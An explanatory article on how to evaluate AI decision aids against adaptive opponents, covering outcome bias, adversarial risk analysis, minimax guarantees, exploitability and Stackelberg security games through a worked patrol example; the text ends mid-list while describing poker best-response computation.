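# Evaluating AI decision aids when outcomes are uncertain and an opponent adapts

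## What makes a decision aid hard to judge when an opponent responds

A decision aid is a system that recommends an action, or ranks several, while a person or an organisation makes the decision. Physicians and military commanders both use such systems, which engineers have built since the 1970s, mostly under the name of decision support systems. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI in the armed forces, recounts that the early ones relied on intricate decision trees and hand-written rules, whereas developers now train many of them on data. A current military aid may sort sensor feeds and intelligence reports, then generate, evaluate and rank courses of action for a commander.

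A physician deciding whether to operate faces chance but no opponent. A border guard or a fraud investigator faces both. An opponent is an agent whose interests conflict with the user's and who makes choices based on what the user does or what the opponent expects the user to do. Chance and opposition together make it hard to tell whether advice was good, because bad luck can spoil the result of sound advice, and poor advice can seem sound until the opponent notices its flaws.

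### From the recommendation to the payoff

A recommendation affects the outcome only through a series of steps. The aid recommends a plan, which is an action or a set of probabilities over actions. The user follows the plan, changes it or ignores it. The opponent, who has watched the user or tries to guess what the user will do, chooses his own action. The result depends on both actions and on chance. For example, a guard at the right gate may happen to be looking away when the intruder arrives. The payoff is the value of the result to the user.

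Evaluators can measure something at each step, starting with the recommendation itself. *Empirical evaluation of decision support systems* (Sojda, 2007) separates verification, which means checking whether a system is internally complete, coherent and logical, from validation, which means checking whether it is realistic and useful to the person deciding. Evaluators can validate an aid by comparing its output with an agreed right answer or historical data, putting it before a panel of experts, or varying the inputs and observing how the outputs change. If they can't test the whole system, they can test its main components. Sojda tested an aid for managing trumpeter swans by comparing predicted swan distributions over 13 years with the observed numbers. That is a fair test for swans because they do not change their behavior in response to a prediction, as an opponent might.

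Experts can rate a plan highly even if no opponent has ever tried to beat it. In the 2000s the US Army had an experimental planning tool called CADET, which turned a commander's outline of a battle into a schedule of up to 500 detailed actions. Kott and Ownby (2015), in *Toward a Research Agenda in Adversarial Reasoning*, report a test in which nine officers graded plans for five scenarios without knowing whether a human staff or CADET had produced them. On a ten-point scale, CADET's plans averaged 4.2 and the human plans 4.4, a difference well within the noise. Each CADET plan took about 0.4 person-hours, compared with 16 for a human staff. The judges never felt that CADET paid too little attention to the enemy, but CADET did not look ahead at all. It applied stored rules that attached a likely enemy reaction to an action and a counteraction to that reaction, and it never compared alternative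 moves. Kott and Ownby call its apparent foresight "largely an illusion". No enemy took part in the test, so the grades measured only how the plans looked to experienced officers.

Evaluators can record reliance, meaning how far users follow the aid's advice, whether that advice is right or wrong. Wood and colleagues collect concerns that the way an aid frames the options may displace the user's own judgement, and that aids may worsen both automation bias, the habit of accepting what a machine proposes, and a bias towards taking action.

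Measuring an opponent's response requires someone or something to play the opponent. *Adversarial Course-of-Action Generation* (2026) simulates one across 50 military scenarios. The planning side won a stylised wargame 92% of the time when the opposing side produced a single response to the plan, but 82% when the opposing side used the best of eight sampled responses. A separate score for the planning side's advantage fell steadily, from .516 against one response to .479 against the best of sixteen. These results come from a model, and choosing the best of sixteen samples is very different from facing a determined enemy. Still, an evaluator who tested only one response would have reported the higher win rate and missed the decline.

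The payoff is what the organisation cares about, but it comes last, and it depends on both the quality of the advice and everything that happened after the advice was given.

### Good decisions and good outcomes

People judge decisions by their outcomes more than they should. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, gave 20 students at the University of Pennsylvania short accounts of medical decisions. In one, a man of 55 with chest pain could have a bypass operation that would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but that killed 8% of the patients who had it. His physician decided to operate. The students rated the decision, and the thinking behind it, on a scale from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (inexcusable). With the same odds and stakes, the mean rating was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the patient died. The study probably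 understated the effect, because every student rated both versions and many remembered their first answer and repeated it.

A patient's death may suggest that the physician missed something, so Baron and Hershey also tested monetary gambles. They told 40 participants that a fair roulette wheel settled every gamble and that the person choosing knew nothing more than the participants did. In one case, a man turned down a certain $200 for an 80% chance of $300, which is worth $240 on average. On a scale from 30 to −30, participants rated his choice 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost. Their ratings also depended on how the rejected option would have turned out. They rated the cautious choice of $200 at 15.1 if the gamble would have failed and 9.3 if it would have paid.

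Their last experiment bears most directly on advice, because 111 students had to say whether they would let someone else decide for them. Another student had already picked between two decks of cards on behalf of both, with $20 each for a red card. One deck was half red, and the other had an unknown mix. In one condition, he drew first from the unknown deck and then switched to the half-red one. After two wins, 13 students became more willing to let him choose again and one became less willing. After two losses, 3 became more willing and 12 less. Yet switching made more sense after losing the first draw, since a black card is evidence against the unknown deck. If users treat an aid as these students treated a classmate, a lucky run will make them rely on it more and an unlucky run will make them rely on it less, regardless of the quality of the advice.

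The bias has held up in a much larger sample. In a preregistered study, *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the bypass case with 692 people online and showed each person only one ending. The mean rating of the decision was 1.78 after success and 0.68 after failure. Seven of the eight students Baron and Hershey asked had said that outcomes should not count, but only 44 people in the replication agreed. Even those 44 rated the decision higher after success (1.71) than after failure (0.96). The replication used a single medical case, so the size of the gap may differ in other settings.

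Outcomes can still be useful evidence. Baron and Hershey grant that a judge who knows less than the decision-maker did can properly use them, since a bad outcome is then some sign of a poor decision. Outcomes also help anyone who faces a run of similar decisions, because repeated results reveal the underlying odds. But an opponent may change those odds between decisions, and then earlier results can mislead.

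Baron and Hershey open with a complaint from Antoine Arnauld's 1662 logic book that people censure a prudent agent for ill effects that arise "through chance or through malicious opposition". An agent who allowed for chance and lost was merely unlucky, but one who ignored a response he could have foreseen made a mistake when he decided, because he should have included the likely response in his estimate of the odds.

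### The terms of the game

To put those odds into numbers, analysts use expected utility: the average value of a plan's possible results, each weighted by its probability. "Utility" is simply a number for how much the user values a result. For a defender who must choose an action d, Banks, Gallego and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)*, give a formula that, for a finite list of possibilities, comes to

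EU(d) = Σ π(a) · p(s | d, a) · u(d, a, s),

where the sum runs over every action a that the opponent might take and every result s that might follow. The last three links of the chain are all in it. The term π(a) is the probability that the opponent takes action a, p(s | d, a) is the chance of result s once both sides have acted, and u is the payoff. Banks and colleagues regard π as the hardest of the three to obtain, since the defender may know neither what the opponent wants and believes nor by what method he makes up his mind.

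A player using a mixed strategy chooses among actions at random, with set probabilities. A player's best response is the action that serves him best, given what the other player does. An opponent who knows the probabilities can work out a best response to them, but he cannot know which action the player will draw on a particular occasion.

Games also differ in whether one side sees the other's plan before choosing. In a simultaneous game neither side does, and the standard solution is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of plans each of which is a best response to the other. In a Stackelberg game one side commits to a plan and the other observes it before choosing. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2011) gives a small example in which the first player gets 1 if both sides move at once and 2.5 if he openly commits to an even mix of his two actions. Deployed security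 aids such as ARMOR, which recommends checkpoints and dog patrols at Los Angeles airport, use the Stackelberg model. Korzhyk and colleagues doubt that it fits some settings, because surveillance takes effort and an attacker may not be able to spot, say, undercover officers.

### One patrol and two sites

A very small game is enough to show the difficulty. One patrol can guard one of two sites, North or South, and an attacker strikes one of them. The defender loses 10 if the attacker hits North unguarded, 4 if the attacker hits South unguarded, and nothing if the site is guarded. The game is zero-sum because the attacker gains exactly what the defender loses. Korzhyk and colleagues point out that real security games are rarely zero-sum. An attacker may care about publicity or the resources an attack takes, neither of which need matter to the defender. The zero-sum assumption is useful because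 simultaneous and Stackelberg play lead to the same answer in a finite two-player zero-sum game, so the defender can work out a safe plan without knowing whether the attacker is watching.

An aid might recommend any of three plans.

| Plan | Loss if the attack falls on North | Loss if the attack falls on South | Loss against an attacker who knows the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always South | 10 | 0 | 10 |
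| Always North | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| North with probability 5/7 | 2.86 | 2.86 | 2.86 |

The fraction in the third plan is the one that makes the attacker indifferent between the two sites. If the patrol guards North with probability p, an attack on North does 10(1 − p) damage on average and an attack on South does 4p. These are equal when p = 10/14 = 5/7, and the average damage is then 20/7, or about 2.86. With a higher p, the attacker could do more damage than this at South, and with a lower p, he could do more at North. The patrol's location also has to be drawn at random. Guarding North from Monday to Friday and South at the weekend keeps the right proportions, but an attacker who knows the schedule can choose the unguarded site every time.

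Now suppose the attacker does not yet know where the patrol stands, and he attacks South thirty times in a row because it is easier to reach. "Always South" stops every attack, for a total loss of 0. "Always North" would have lost 120, and the mixed plan about 86 on average. "Always South" is therefore perfect when judged by payoff, and also when judged by accuracy, because its forecast that the next attack will fall on South was right all thirty times.

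Then the attacker notices, and his best response is to attack North, where the defender loses 10 each time. After twelve such attacks, "always South" has lost 120 in total, the same as the mixed plan would lose on average over all forty-two. A sensible defender would abandon the plan well before then, but only after taking some losses that he could not have foreseen from the thirty good results. The flaw was there from the first day, and anyone could have found it by asking what an attacker who knew the plan would do.

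### Why weather is easier

In a version of the example with storms instead of an attacker, a crew can protect one of the two sites, the losses are the same as before, and storms hit North one time in ten and South the other nine. "Always South" now loses an average of 1 per storm, compared with 3.6 for "always North" and 2.86 for the mixed plan. It will remain the best of the three as long as the climate doesn't change, because the crew's location doesn't affect where storms go. In the formula for expected utility, π is the same for every d. Past storms are therefore evidence about future ones, and a long record of correct forecasts is a good reason to trust the forecaster. With an attacker who watches, π depends on the plan, so a record gathered under one plan may not describe what he will do under another, or even under the same plan once he has understood it.

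The best way to divide a limited resource among sites depends on whether the risk comes from chance or from an adversary. Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009) solve both cases in *Nature plays with dice*. In their solution, the best policy against chance is to concentrate the resource on the priority sites, where it has the most effect, as the crew does at South. Against an adversary, it is best to spread the resource to reduce the potential damage at the most vulnerable sites. The 5/7 plan does this with a single patrol by dividing its time.

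### Five criteria

If neither a good payoff nor a high accuracy score is enough to judge a decision aid, an evaluator needs another standard, and five are in use. First, the evaluator can describe how the opponent is likely to choose and judge a plan by its expected utility under that description, as in adversarial risk analysis. Second, the evaluator can judge a plan by the result it guarantees against the worst the opponent can do. *Robust Bayesian Decision Making under Adversarial Uncertainty* (2026) adopts this standard for decisions under attack, and exploitability measures how far a plan falls short of the best such guarantee. Third, the evaluator can run the plan against many plausible opponents and judge it by regret, the gap between its result and that of the best plan for the opponent actually faced, often with special attention to the worst few cases. Fourth, the evaluator can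 test how easily an opponent could change the aid's recommendations by tampering with its data or staging their own behaviour. Fifth, the evaluator can deploy the aid and compare what happens to its users, and to the attacks on them, with and without it.

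## Judging by expected utility under a model of the opponent

An aid meets the first criterion if the plan it recommends has the highest expected utility, given everything the user believes about the opponent. A defender choosing where to send a patrol is betting on where the attack will fall. Most defenders know something relevant, such as what the attacker has done before or can afford, and advice that ignored it would be worse than it needed to be. Bayesian statisticians, who use probabilities to express degrees of belief, therefore want the defender to use this knowledge to forecast the attacker's choice and pick the plan that does best against that forecast.

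The evaluation then depends on how the analyst forecasts the opponent's actions. Adversarial risk analysis, a method for deriving this forecast, was developed in opposition to the older practice of asking experts for the number directly.

### Threat × vulnerability × consequence

Engineers developed the older practice to study nuclear reactor accidents. After the attacks of September 2001, as Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, recount, US national laboratories proposed it to the new Department of Homeland Security for terrorism. The usual formula was

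Risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence.

Threat is the probability of an attack, vulnerability is the probability that an attack succeeds if it occurs, and consequence is the loss if it succeeds. An agency can score every target by multiplying the three and protect the targets with the highest scores. In the patrol game, suppose experts estimate a 0.2 probability that the attack falls on North. North unguarded then scores 0.2 × 1 × 10 = 2, South unguarded scores 0.8 × 1 × 4 = 3.2, and the patrol goes to South.

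The formula's arithmetic is sound. The product is an expected loss, which makes the formula a crude form of expected-utility analysis. Its weakness is that the first factor stays the same whatever the defender does.

In *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"*, Cox (2008) argued that scores from this formula can misdirect protective spending, with examples from a framework that Homeland Security used for critical assets. One of his objections, which Brown and Cox restate, is that the formula leaves out correlations among its factors. Suppose a site is unguarded on half of all days and an attacker strikes on half of all days. Multiplying the two gives a successful attack on a quarter of days. But an attacker who can see the guard will strike on the unguarded days, and so succeed on half of all days. Scoring targets separately also doesn't show how to spread protection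 across them. Cox's alternative, which SecurityInfoWatch's *Study findings provide new insights into terrorism* quotes, was a two-level optimisation in which the defender predicts the attacker's best response to each possible defence, then chooses a defence with those responses in mind.

Brown and Cox add that an attacker may read the risk assessment. Suppose experts rank five possible attacks by likelihood. The attacker avoids the top two because the defender will have prepared for them, and the bottom two because they would probably fail. He carries out the third, so his response to the ranking makes it wrong, however good the experts were.

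Keeping the assessment secret does not solve the problem, because the attacker can do his own research. In another of their examples, attack A has a 30% chance of success and attack B has a 60% chance, and either would kill a million people. The defender can reduce the deaths from one attack to 100,000, or from each to 200,000. Based on the figures both sides know, the attacker should choose B, so the defender should protect fully against B. But suppose the attacker can find out beforehand whether B would work. There is a 60% chance that it would, in which case he uses it. Otherwise he uses A, which still has a 30% chance of success. Full protection against B now saves 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000 lives on average, while partial protection against both saves 0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000.

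Brown and Cox conclude that a defender should hedge against what the attacker may know. Their calculation is itself an expected-utility analysis with a better model of the attacker. It is an objection to forecasting the attacker's choice from the experts' own information, and a Bayesian can accept it without abandoning any of their principles. Brown and Cox allow that an analyst could model the attacker's future information with decision trees or game trees.

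Their last example concerns records of past attacks, in which the defender cannot tell elite attackers from ordinary ones.

| Successful attacks | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Elite attackers | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary attackers | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All attackers | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

Within each group of attackers, type B succeeds about twice as often as type A. The defender has only the bottom row, where type A appears four times as dangerous only because of which attackers used each method in the past. If the defender strengthens protection against A and the attackers switch to B, the success rate within each group roughly doubles.

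### Making the attacker's choice an output

The largest application of expert-supplied probabilities was Homeland Security's 2006 Biological Threat Risk Assessment, a computer model that ranked 28 biological agents by risk. It used an event tree, a diagram of every sequence of events from a terrorist group's decision to attack through to the final casualties. Experts assigned probabilities to the terrorists' choices, including the target and the pathogen, as they might to an earthquake or a mechanical failure.

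The US National Research Council reviewed the model in 2008 and advised the department not to use it until it had corrected the faults. Some were plain mathematical errors, but the most basic fault was that the model treated terrorists' decisions as random events. The committee wrote that in a problem this complex, the probability that an adversary chooses some action "should be an output of analysis, not an input". It said analysts should describe what terrorists want and can do, assume they can observe American defences, and work out what they would choose. The committee also doubted that the numbers would still hold after a first attack, which would change every assumption in the model.

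*Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008) uses the September 2001 attacks to illustrate how assigning probabilities to attackers' choices can understate risk. Experts using this method before the attacks would have given small probabilities to the choice of the World Trade Center as a target and of aircraft as weapons. Multiplying these would have made the risk look negligible. The multiplication is valid if each probability takes account of the earlier choices and the attackers' aims. But an expert who considers the choices one at a time may rate each as unlikely, even though together they make up a plan that serves the attackers well.

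The critics did not discredit threat, vulnerability and consequence as components of risk. The National Academies' *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) found it suitable to treat risk as a function of the three. That function need not be their product, and it can let threat depend on the defences.

Merrick and Parnell (2011), in *A Comparative Analysis of PRA and Intelligent Adversary Methods*, applied event trees, decision trees, game theory and several other techniques to one problem, screening shipping containers for radiological material. They found that forecasting the attacker's choice directly is a complex judgement, especially because the attacker adapts to the defence. Adversarial risk analysis and a related method break this judgement into smaller ones and show how the risk shifts when the defender acts. Because the examples were illustrative,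 the comparison shows what each method requires and what can be learned from using it, but not which method best predicts real attackers.

*Is Screening Cargo Containers for Smuggled Nuclear Threats Worthwhile?* (Merrick and McLay, 2010) shows how much the forecast matters. Merrick and McLay start from a one-in-ten chance that someone tries to smuggle radiological material into the United States by container within ten years. Over that period 204 million containers arrive, so the chance for each is about 5 in 10 billion. In their model, half of the undetected shipments lead to a dirty-bomb attack costing $40 billion, which gives an unscreened container an expected loss of $10. Screening it costs $6. But nearly all alarms are false, and even after one, the expected loss from letting the container through is only about $320, while an inspection costs $600. The best decision is therefore not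 to screen at all, since it would be better to ignore any alarm.

That result assumes that smugglers behave the same way whether or not customs officers screen. Merrick and McLay treat deterrence as a fall in the probability that a container holds a threat. On their base figures, a $6 screening whose only benefit was deterrence would have to cut that probability by more than 60% to pay for itself. Even then, the country might gain less than calculated, because smugglers could switch to private boats or air cargo.

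### How adversarial risk analysis works

*Adversarial Risk Analysis* (Rios Insua, Rios and Banks, 2009) combines statistical risk analysis with game theory to make such forecasts. The analyst takes one side, here the defender's, and treats whatever the defender does not know about the attacker as random.

Banks and colleagues divide the defender's uncertainty into three kinds. Aleatory uncertainty is about the result once both sides have acted. For example, a guard at the right gate might look away. Epistemic uncertainty is about the attacker's values, beliefs and resources. Concept uncertainty is about how the attacker reasons, which might mean computing an equilibrium, following a habit or picking at random. In the expected utility formula, aleatory uncertainty goes into p(s | d, a), while epistemic and concept uncertainty go into the forecast π(a), which becomes π(a | d) if the attacker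 sees the defender's plan first.

To build the forecast, the analyst solves the attacker's problem many times with different guesses about him. In the patrol game, suppose the attacker cannot see where the patrol is. The defender believes the attacker gains 10 from a successful strike on North and 4 from one on South, but that North takes extra effort. This effort means the game is no longer zero-sum. The defender considers every value of the effort from 0 to 15 equally likely, and believes the attacker thinks the patrol is equally likely to be at either site.

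1. Draw a value for the extra effort at random, say 7.
2. Solve the attacker's problem for that value. North offers him half of 10 minus 7, or −2, and South offers half of 4, or 2, so he strikes South.
3. Repeat with many more draws. He strikes North whenever the effort is below 3, because 5 minus the effort is then more than 2.
4. Count the results. Of 1,000 draws, about 200 fall below 3, so the forecast is a 0.2 chance that the attack falls on North.
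5. Put the forecast into the formula and choose the plan with the highest expected utility.

A fuller analysis would also draw the attacker's beliefs at random, along with the value he places on each site.

This calculation is quick for two sites, but the number of computations grows very fast as sites are added. El-Amine (2021), in *Computational Efficiency in Multivariate Adversarial Risk Analysis Models*, lets each side divide its resources among several targets in steps of a tenth. Two targets require over 1 million computations, three over 4 billion, and five about 10 quadrillion. El-Amine considers an exact solution impractical for three or more targets and approximates it by simulation. The most extensive real application El-Amine found was for a railway troubled by pickpockets and fare evaders. Its analysts also had to use an approximate search, even though they gave the offenders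 only two options, to steal or not.

### The patrol game with a forecast

With a 0.2 chance that the attack falls on North, the three plans compare as follows.

| Plan | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| Always South | 0.2 × 10 = 2.0 |
| North with probability 5/7 | 2.86 |
| Always North | 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 |

The aid should recommend "always South". If q is the chance of an attack on North, that plan loses 10q on average. The mixed plan loses 20/7 wherever the attack falls, so "always South" is better when q is below 2/7, or about 0.29. When q is above 2/7, "always North" is best, with an average loss of 4(1 − q), which is below 20/7. Against a fixed forecast, a random plan's expected loss is an average of the losses of the actions it mixes, so it cannot beat the best of them.

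This standard seems to justify a plan that looked foolish once the attacker had noticed it. A Bayesian would say that "always South" was good advice as long as the defender had good reason to think the attacker could not learn where the patrol was. If the attacker could learn this, the mistake was to use a forecast that did not depend on the plan.

Suppose instead that he watches the patrol and learns the probabilities, while the defender's beliefs about the extra effort stay the same. Under "always South" he strikes North whenever the effort is below 10. The chance of that is 2/3, and the defender's expected loss is 6.67. Under "always North" he strikes South, and the loss is 4. If the patrol guards North with some probability p up to 5/7, he strikes North when the effort is below 10 − 14p, and the expected loss is

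4p + (10 − 14p)² / 15.

The expected loss is lowest, at about 2.55, when p is about 0.56. Against an attacker who watches, expected utility therefore also favours a mixed plan, but one that guards North less than 5/7 of the time, because the attacker probably loses something extra by striking there. If the defender's beliefs are right, this plan reduces the expected loss by about 0.31 per attack compared with the 5/7 plan. If the attacker in fact loses nothing extra at North, he strikes there and the defender loses 4.39, a risk that a worst-case guarantee would rule out.

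Game theorists have long handled an opponent whose values are unknown with John Harsanyi's approach, which treats each player as one of several possible types and assumes that all players share the same probabilities for the types. Banks and colleagues show that Harsanyi's approach and adversarial risk analysis recommend the same thing when the attacker sees the defender's plan before acting, but can differ when both sides move at once. In *Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling*, Rios and Rios Insua object that the shared probabilities would require the defender and the terrorist to reveal their true beliefs to each other, whereas their own method needs only the defender's beliefs.

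### Guessing what the attacker expects

The forecast of 0.2 relied on a guess that the attacker thinks the patrol is equally likely to be at either site. To derive that belief instead of guessing it, the analyst would have to model how the attacker predicts the defender, including how the attacker thinks the defender predicts him.

Level-k reasoning cuts the regress off after a fixed number of steps. A level-0 player does not think about the opponent. A level-1 player chooses the best response to a level-0 opponent, a level-2 player the best response to a level-1 opponent, and so on. In the patrol game, if a level-0 attacker strikes South out of habit, a level-1 defender guards South. A level-2 attacker expects this and strikes North, so a level-3 defender guards North. A level-5 defender guards South again, so the choice of patrol can depend heavily on the level assumed. Banks and colleagues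 cite studies in which people rarely went beyond level 2, except in highly structured games such as chess. Even if that is right in general, an analyst still has to decide what it implies for a particular attacker.

Each step also requires more judgements. A defender who forecasts directly from past attacks needs three: the forecast, a utility function and the chances of each result. If the analyst derives the forecast from the attacker's problem, it is replaced by three judgements about the attacker's utilities, his view of the chances and his prediction of the defender, for a total of five. Deriving that prediction in the same way raises the total to seven, and most of the added judgements concern what one person thinks another person thinks. Rios and Rios Insua would stop when the defender has no more information to offer. The analyst then uses a noninformative distribution, which favours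 no answer over another, and checks whether the recommendation depends on it.

The analyst can also use several accounts of how the attacker reasons. Rios Insua, Banks and Rios (2016), in *Modeling Opponents in Adversarial Risk Analysis*, give each account a probability, average the forecasts, and update the probabilities as they observe the attacker's choices. The accounts can include prospect theory, which describes how people weigh gains, losses and chances. Merrick and Leclerc (2014), in *Modeling Adversaries in Counterterrorism Decisions Using Prospect Theory*, adapted existing methods to attackers who reason this way, because experiments show that unaided people do not maximise expected utility.

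Updating works well only if the accounts make different predictions. Suppose that before the thirty attacks on South, the defender thought three kinds of attacker were equally likely. One always strikes South. Another plays the equilibrium of the original game, which means striking North 2/7 of the time. The third is watching the patrol and will strike South until he is sure of its routine. The equilibrium attacker had only a (5/7)³⁰ chance of striking South all thirty times, about 1 in 24,000, so the record almost rules him out. The other two would both have produced exactly these attacks, so the defender should still think them equally likely, even though the one watching the patrol is about to strike North.

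### Testing the inputs

Rios and Rios Insua say that Harsanyi's main objection to the Bayesian approach was the difficulty of assessing probabilities for an adversary's actions. Brown and Cox object that experts disagree about the probabilities they supply and that nobody can reproduce their assessments independently. They write, "This is not science." Adversarial risk analysis replaces one guessed number with several, and an analyst who has no idea how likely an attack is may know no more about what the attacker thinks of the defender.

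Defenders of the method reply that a recommendation seldom needs the exact number, only which side of a threshold it falls on. Sensitivity analysis can test this by varying the inputs over a plausible range to see whether the advice changes. Rios and Rios Insua give the example of Homeland Security deciding whether to put undercover marshals on all flights. The department values a flight without a successful hijacking at 80 with marshals and 100 without them, and a successful hijacking at 0 with marshals and 10 without. If terrorists attempt a hijacking, it succeeds 10% of the time with marshals and 80% without. When the chance of an attempt is π, the expected utility is 80 − 8π with marshals and 100 − 72π without, so marshals are the better choice if π is above 0.3125. Rios and Rios Insua describe two classes of terrorist, with several distributions for what each wants and believes, but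 the decision depends only on whether π is above or below 0.3125.

The container figures fail a test of this kind. Merrick and McLay let the probability of a threat in a container range up to ten times its base value. At the top of the range, an unscreened container carries an expected loss of $100. Screening it and inspecting after an alarm reduces the total cost, including losses from any remaining attacks, to about $49. Screening is clearly worthwhile at that probability, although it was not at the base value. Merrick and McLay conclude that the answer depends on key inputs, including how the people affected value objectives other than cost.

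The weak point in the patrol game is the assumption about what the attacker believes. The forecast of 0.2 assumed that he sees a 0.5 chance of finding the patrol at North. If he sees a 0.4 chance instead, he strikes North whenever the extra effort is below 4.4, the forecast rises to 0.29, and "always North" becomes the best plan. A small change in the assumed belief therefore reverses the advice. This does little harm near the threshold, where all three plans lose between 2.8 and 3.0 on average. A large error could do much more harm, because if the true chance of an attack on North were 0.9, "always South" would lose 9 per attack, compared with 0.4 for "always North".

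An analyst can test only the inputs and ranges that someone has thought of. In Brown and Cox's example of the two attacks, varying the 30% and 60% chances of success by a few points would not change the advice, and it would not reveal that the attacker could find out in advance whether B would work. But when the whole plausible range lies on one side of the threshold, the defender can stop arguing about the exact probability, because knowing more about it could not change the decision. When the range includes the threshold, the defender can try to learn more about the attacker or, as Brown and Cox advise, choose the plan with the smallest maximum expected loss over all the probabilities still possible.

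## Judging by the guarantee against the best possible response

Brown and Cox would choose the plan with the smallest maximum loss when the defender cannot narrow the forecast. Game theorists ordinarily judge plans this way. An attacker with time and a motive can watch the patrols, make trial runs or talk to a former employee. If the aid is a commercial product, he may be able to buy a copy. He needs only one weak point, and he will keep using it as long as it works. A plan is therefore worth what it yields against the attacker's best response, because the defender will get that result once the attacker understands the plan. Any better result depends on the attacker's ignorance, which the defender cannot measure and does not control.

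Experts often disagree about what an attacker will do, but evaluators who agree on the payoffs will compute the same guarantee. The guarantee also holds if the defender publishes the plan's probabilities, as long as he hides each day's draw.

### The minimax theorem and exploitability

If the defender in the patrol game cannot randomise, the lowest maximum loss he can guarantee is 4, by always guarding North. An attacker who had to announce a single site could not guarantee himself any gain, because the patrol would be waiting there. Any result between 0 and 4 seems to depend on who outguesses whom.

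In 1928 John von Neumann, the founder of modern game theory, published a theorem that closes this gap for every two-player zero-sum game with a finite number of actions. Let L(x, y) be the defender's average loss when he uses the mixed strategy x and the attacker uses the mixed strategy y. Then

min over x of max over y of L(x, y) = max over y of min over x of L(x, y) = v.

The left side is the smallest average loss the defender can guarantee when the attacker knows x and responds to it. The right side is the most damage the attacker can guarantee when the defender knows y and responds to it. The two sides are equal by the minimax theorem, and their common value, v, is called the value of the game.

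In the patrol game, v is 20/7, or about 2.86. The defender's 5/7 plan loses this much on average wherever the attacker strikes. The attacker can guarantee the same average loss by striking North with probability 2/7. "Always South" and "always North" then both lose 2.86 on average, so the defender cannot guarantee a smaller loss, even knowing the attacker's probabilities.

Exploitability measures how far a plan falls short of this. Johanson, Waugh and colleagues (2011), in *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*, define it as the value of the game minus what the plan earns against a best response. In terms of losses, this is

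exploitability(x) = max over y of L(x, y) − v.

| Plan | Loss against a best response | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Always South | 10 | 7.14 |
| North with probability 0.56 | 4.39 | 1.53 |
| Always North | 4 | 1.14 |
| North with probability 5/7 | 2.86 | 0 |

The 0.56 plan had the lowest expected loss against an attacker who is watching, given the defender's beliefs about the extra effort of striking North. However, it is more exploitable than always guarding North. The rankings differ because exploitability doesn't take into account how likely the worst case is.

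### Attackers with different payoffs

When the game is not zero-sum, a defender who knows what the attacker wants can often do better than v. Jain, An and Tambe describe the model behind ARMOR and several other deployed aids in *Security Games Applied to Real-World*. Each target has four payoffs, two for each side, depending on whether the target is covered. The Stackelberg solution is the set of coverage probabilities that is best for the defender when the attacker learns them and picks the best target for himself.

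Suppose the defender knows that striking North takes the attacker extra effort worth exactly 3. The attacker then expects 10(1 − p) − 3 at North and 4p at South, which are equal when p is one half. If the patrol guards North with probability 0.51, the attacker expects 1.90 at North and 2.04 at South, so he attacks South. The defender loses 2.04 on average instead of 2.86. Guarding North more than this would increase the defender's expected loss, because the attacker would still choose South and find it guarded less often.

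When p is exactly one half, the attacker has no reason to prefer either site, but the defender loses 2 if the attacker picks South and 5 if he picks North. The deployed aids that Jain and colleagues describe use the strong Stackelberg equilibrium, which assumes that an indifferent attacker picks whatever suits the defender. Jain and colleagues justify this optimistic assumption on the grounds that the defender can move p slightly away from the tie, to 0.51 for example, and so give the attacker a reason to make that choice. Li, Meng and colleagues (2022) note in *A Survey of Decision Making in Adversarial Games* that the opposite assumption, in which ties go against the defender, sometimes leaves a game with no solution. In the patrol game, the loss would then fall towards 2 as p approaches one half from above but jump to 5 at one half itself, so for every plan there is a better one.

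Moving away from the tie does not protect the defender if he is wrong about the attacker's payoffs. If the extra effort is really 2.5, an attacker facing the 0.51 plan expects 2.40 at North, so he strikes there and the defender loses 4.90. With the 5/7 plan, the defender still loses 2.86, because that plan's guarantee depends only on his own losses. An evaluator who sees only the Stackelberg figure of 2.04 would miss this, so asking for the worst-case loss as well is useful.

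When the defender is unsure what the attacker wants, the model can include several types of attacker, as ARMOR does, following Harsanyi's approach. Somebody then has to supply a probability for each type, so the model still depends on a forecast, but of what attackers want instead of where they will strike. According to Li and colleagues, an analyst can find the best commitment efficiently against one type of opponent, but with several types the problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method stays fast as the problem grows. Large problems can be difficult even without several types. The algorithm behind ARMOR could not handle the schedules of US air marshals, who must cover thousands of flights a day on tours that leave time to board, fly and disembark, so the developers of the aid for that service had to use a much faster one.

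### Finding the best response in a large game

Finding the best response in the patrol game means comparing two numbers, but in a larger game the opponent may have more strategies than anyone could list. Researchers have carried the exact calculation furthest in heads-up limit Texas hold'em, a form of poker for two players with fixed bet sizes. Each player holds two private cards, and up to five shared cards appear between rounds of betting. A strategy specifies how often to fold, call or raise in every situation a player could face.

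The standard method works backwards from the end of the game. At each possible ending, the program calculates how likely the opponent is to have reached it with each hand, and uses this to calculate the ending's average value. It then moves back through the game, picking the most valuable action wherever the responding player has a choice and adding up the values of the possible outcomes wherever the opponent acts or cards are dealt. This visits each state of the game only once, but there are 9.17 × 10¹⁷ states, so it would take about ten years at three billion states a second.

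Johanson and colleagues reduced this to about a day in four ways.

1. The program follows the game as a spectator would see it, from the bets and shared cards alone. At each point it handles all of a player's possible hands together, up to 1,326 of them, and looks up the opponent's probabilities once instead of once per hand. Johanson and colleagues estimate that this made the calculation about 110 times faster.
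2. When the players show their cards, only the order of the hands matters. The program sorts them by strength and keeps running totals instead of comparing every pair, which makes this step 7.7 times faster.
3. Suits are interchangeable until the shared cards distinguish them. Treating equivalent deals as one shrinks the tree by a factor of 21.5.
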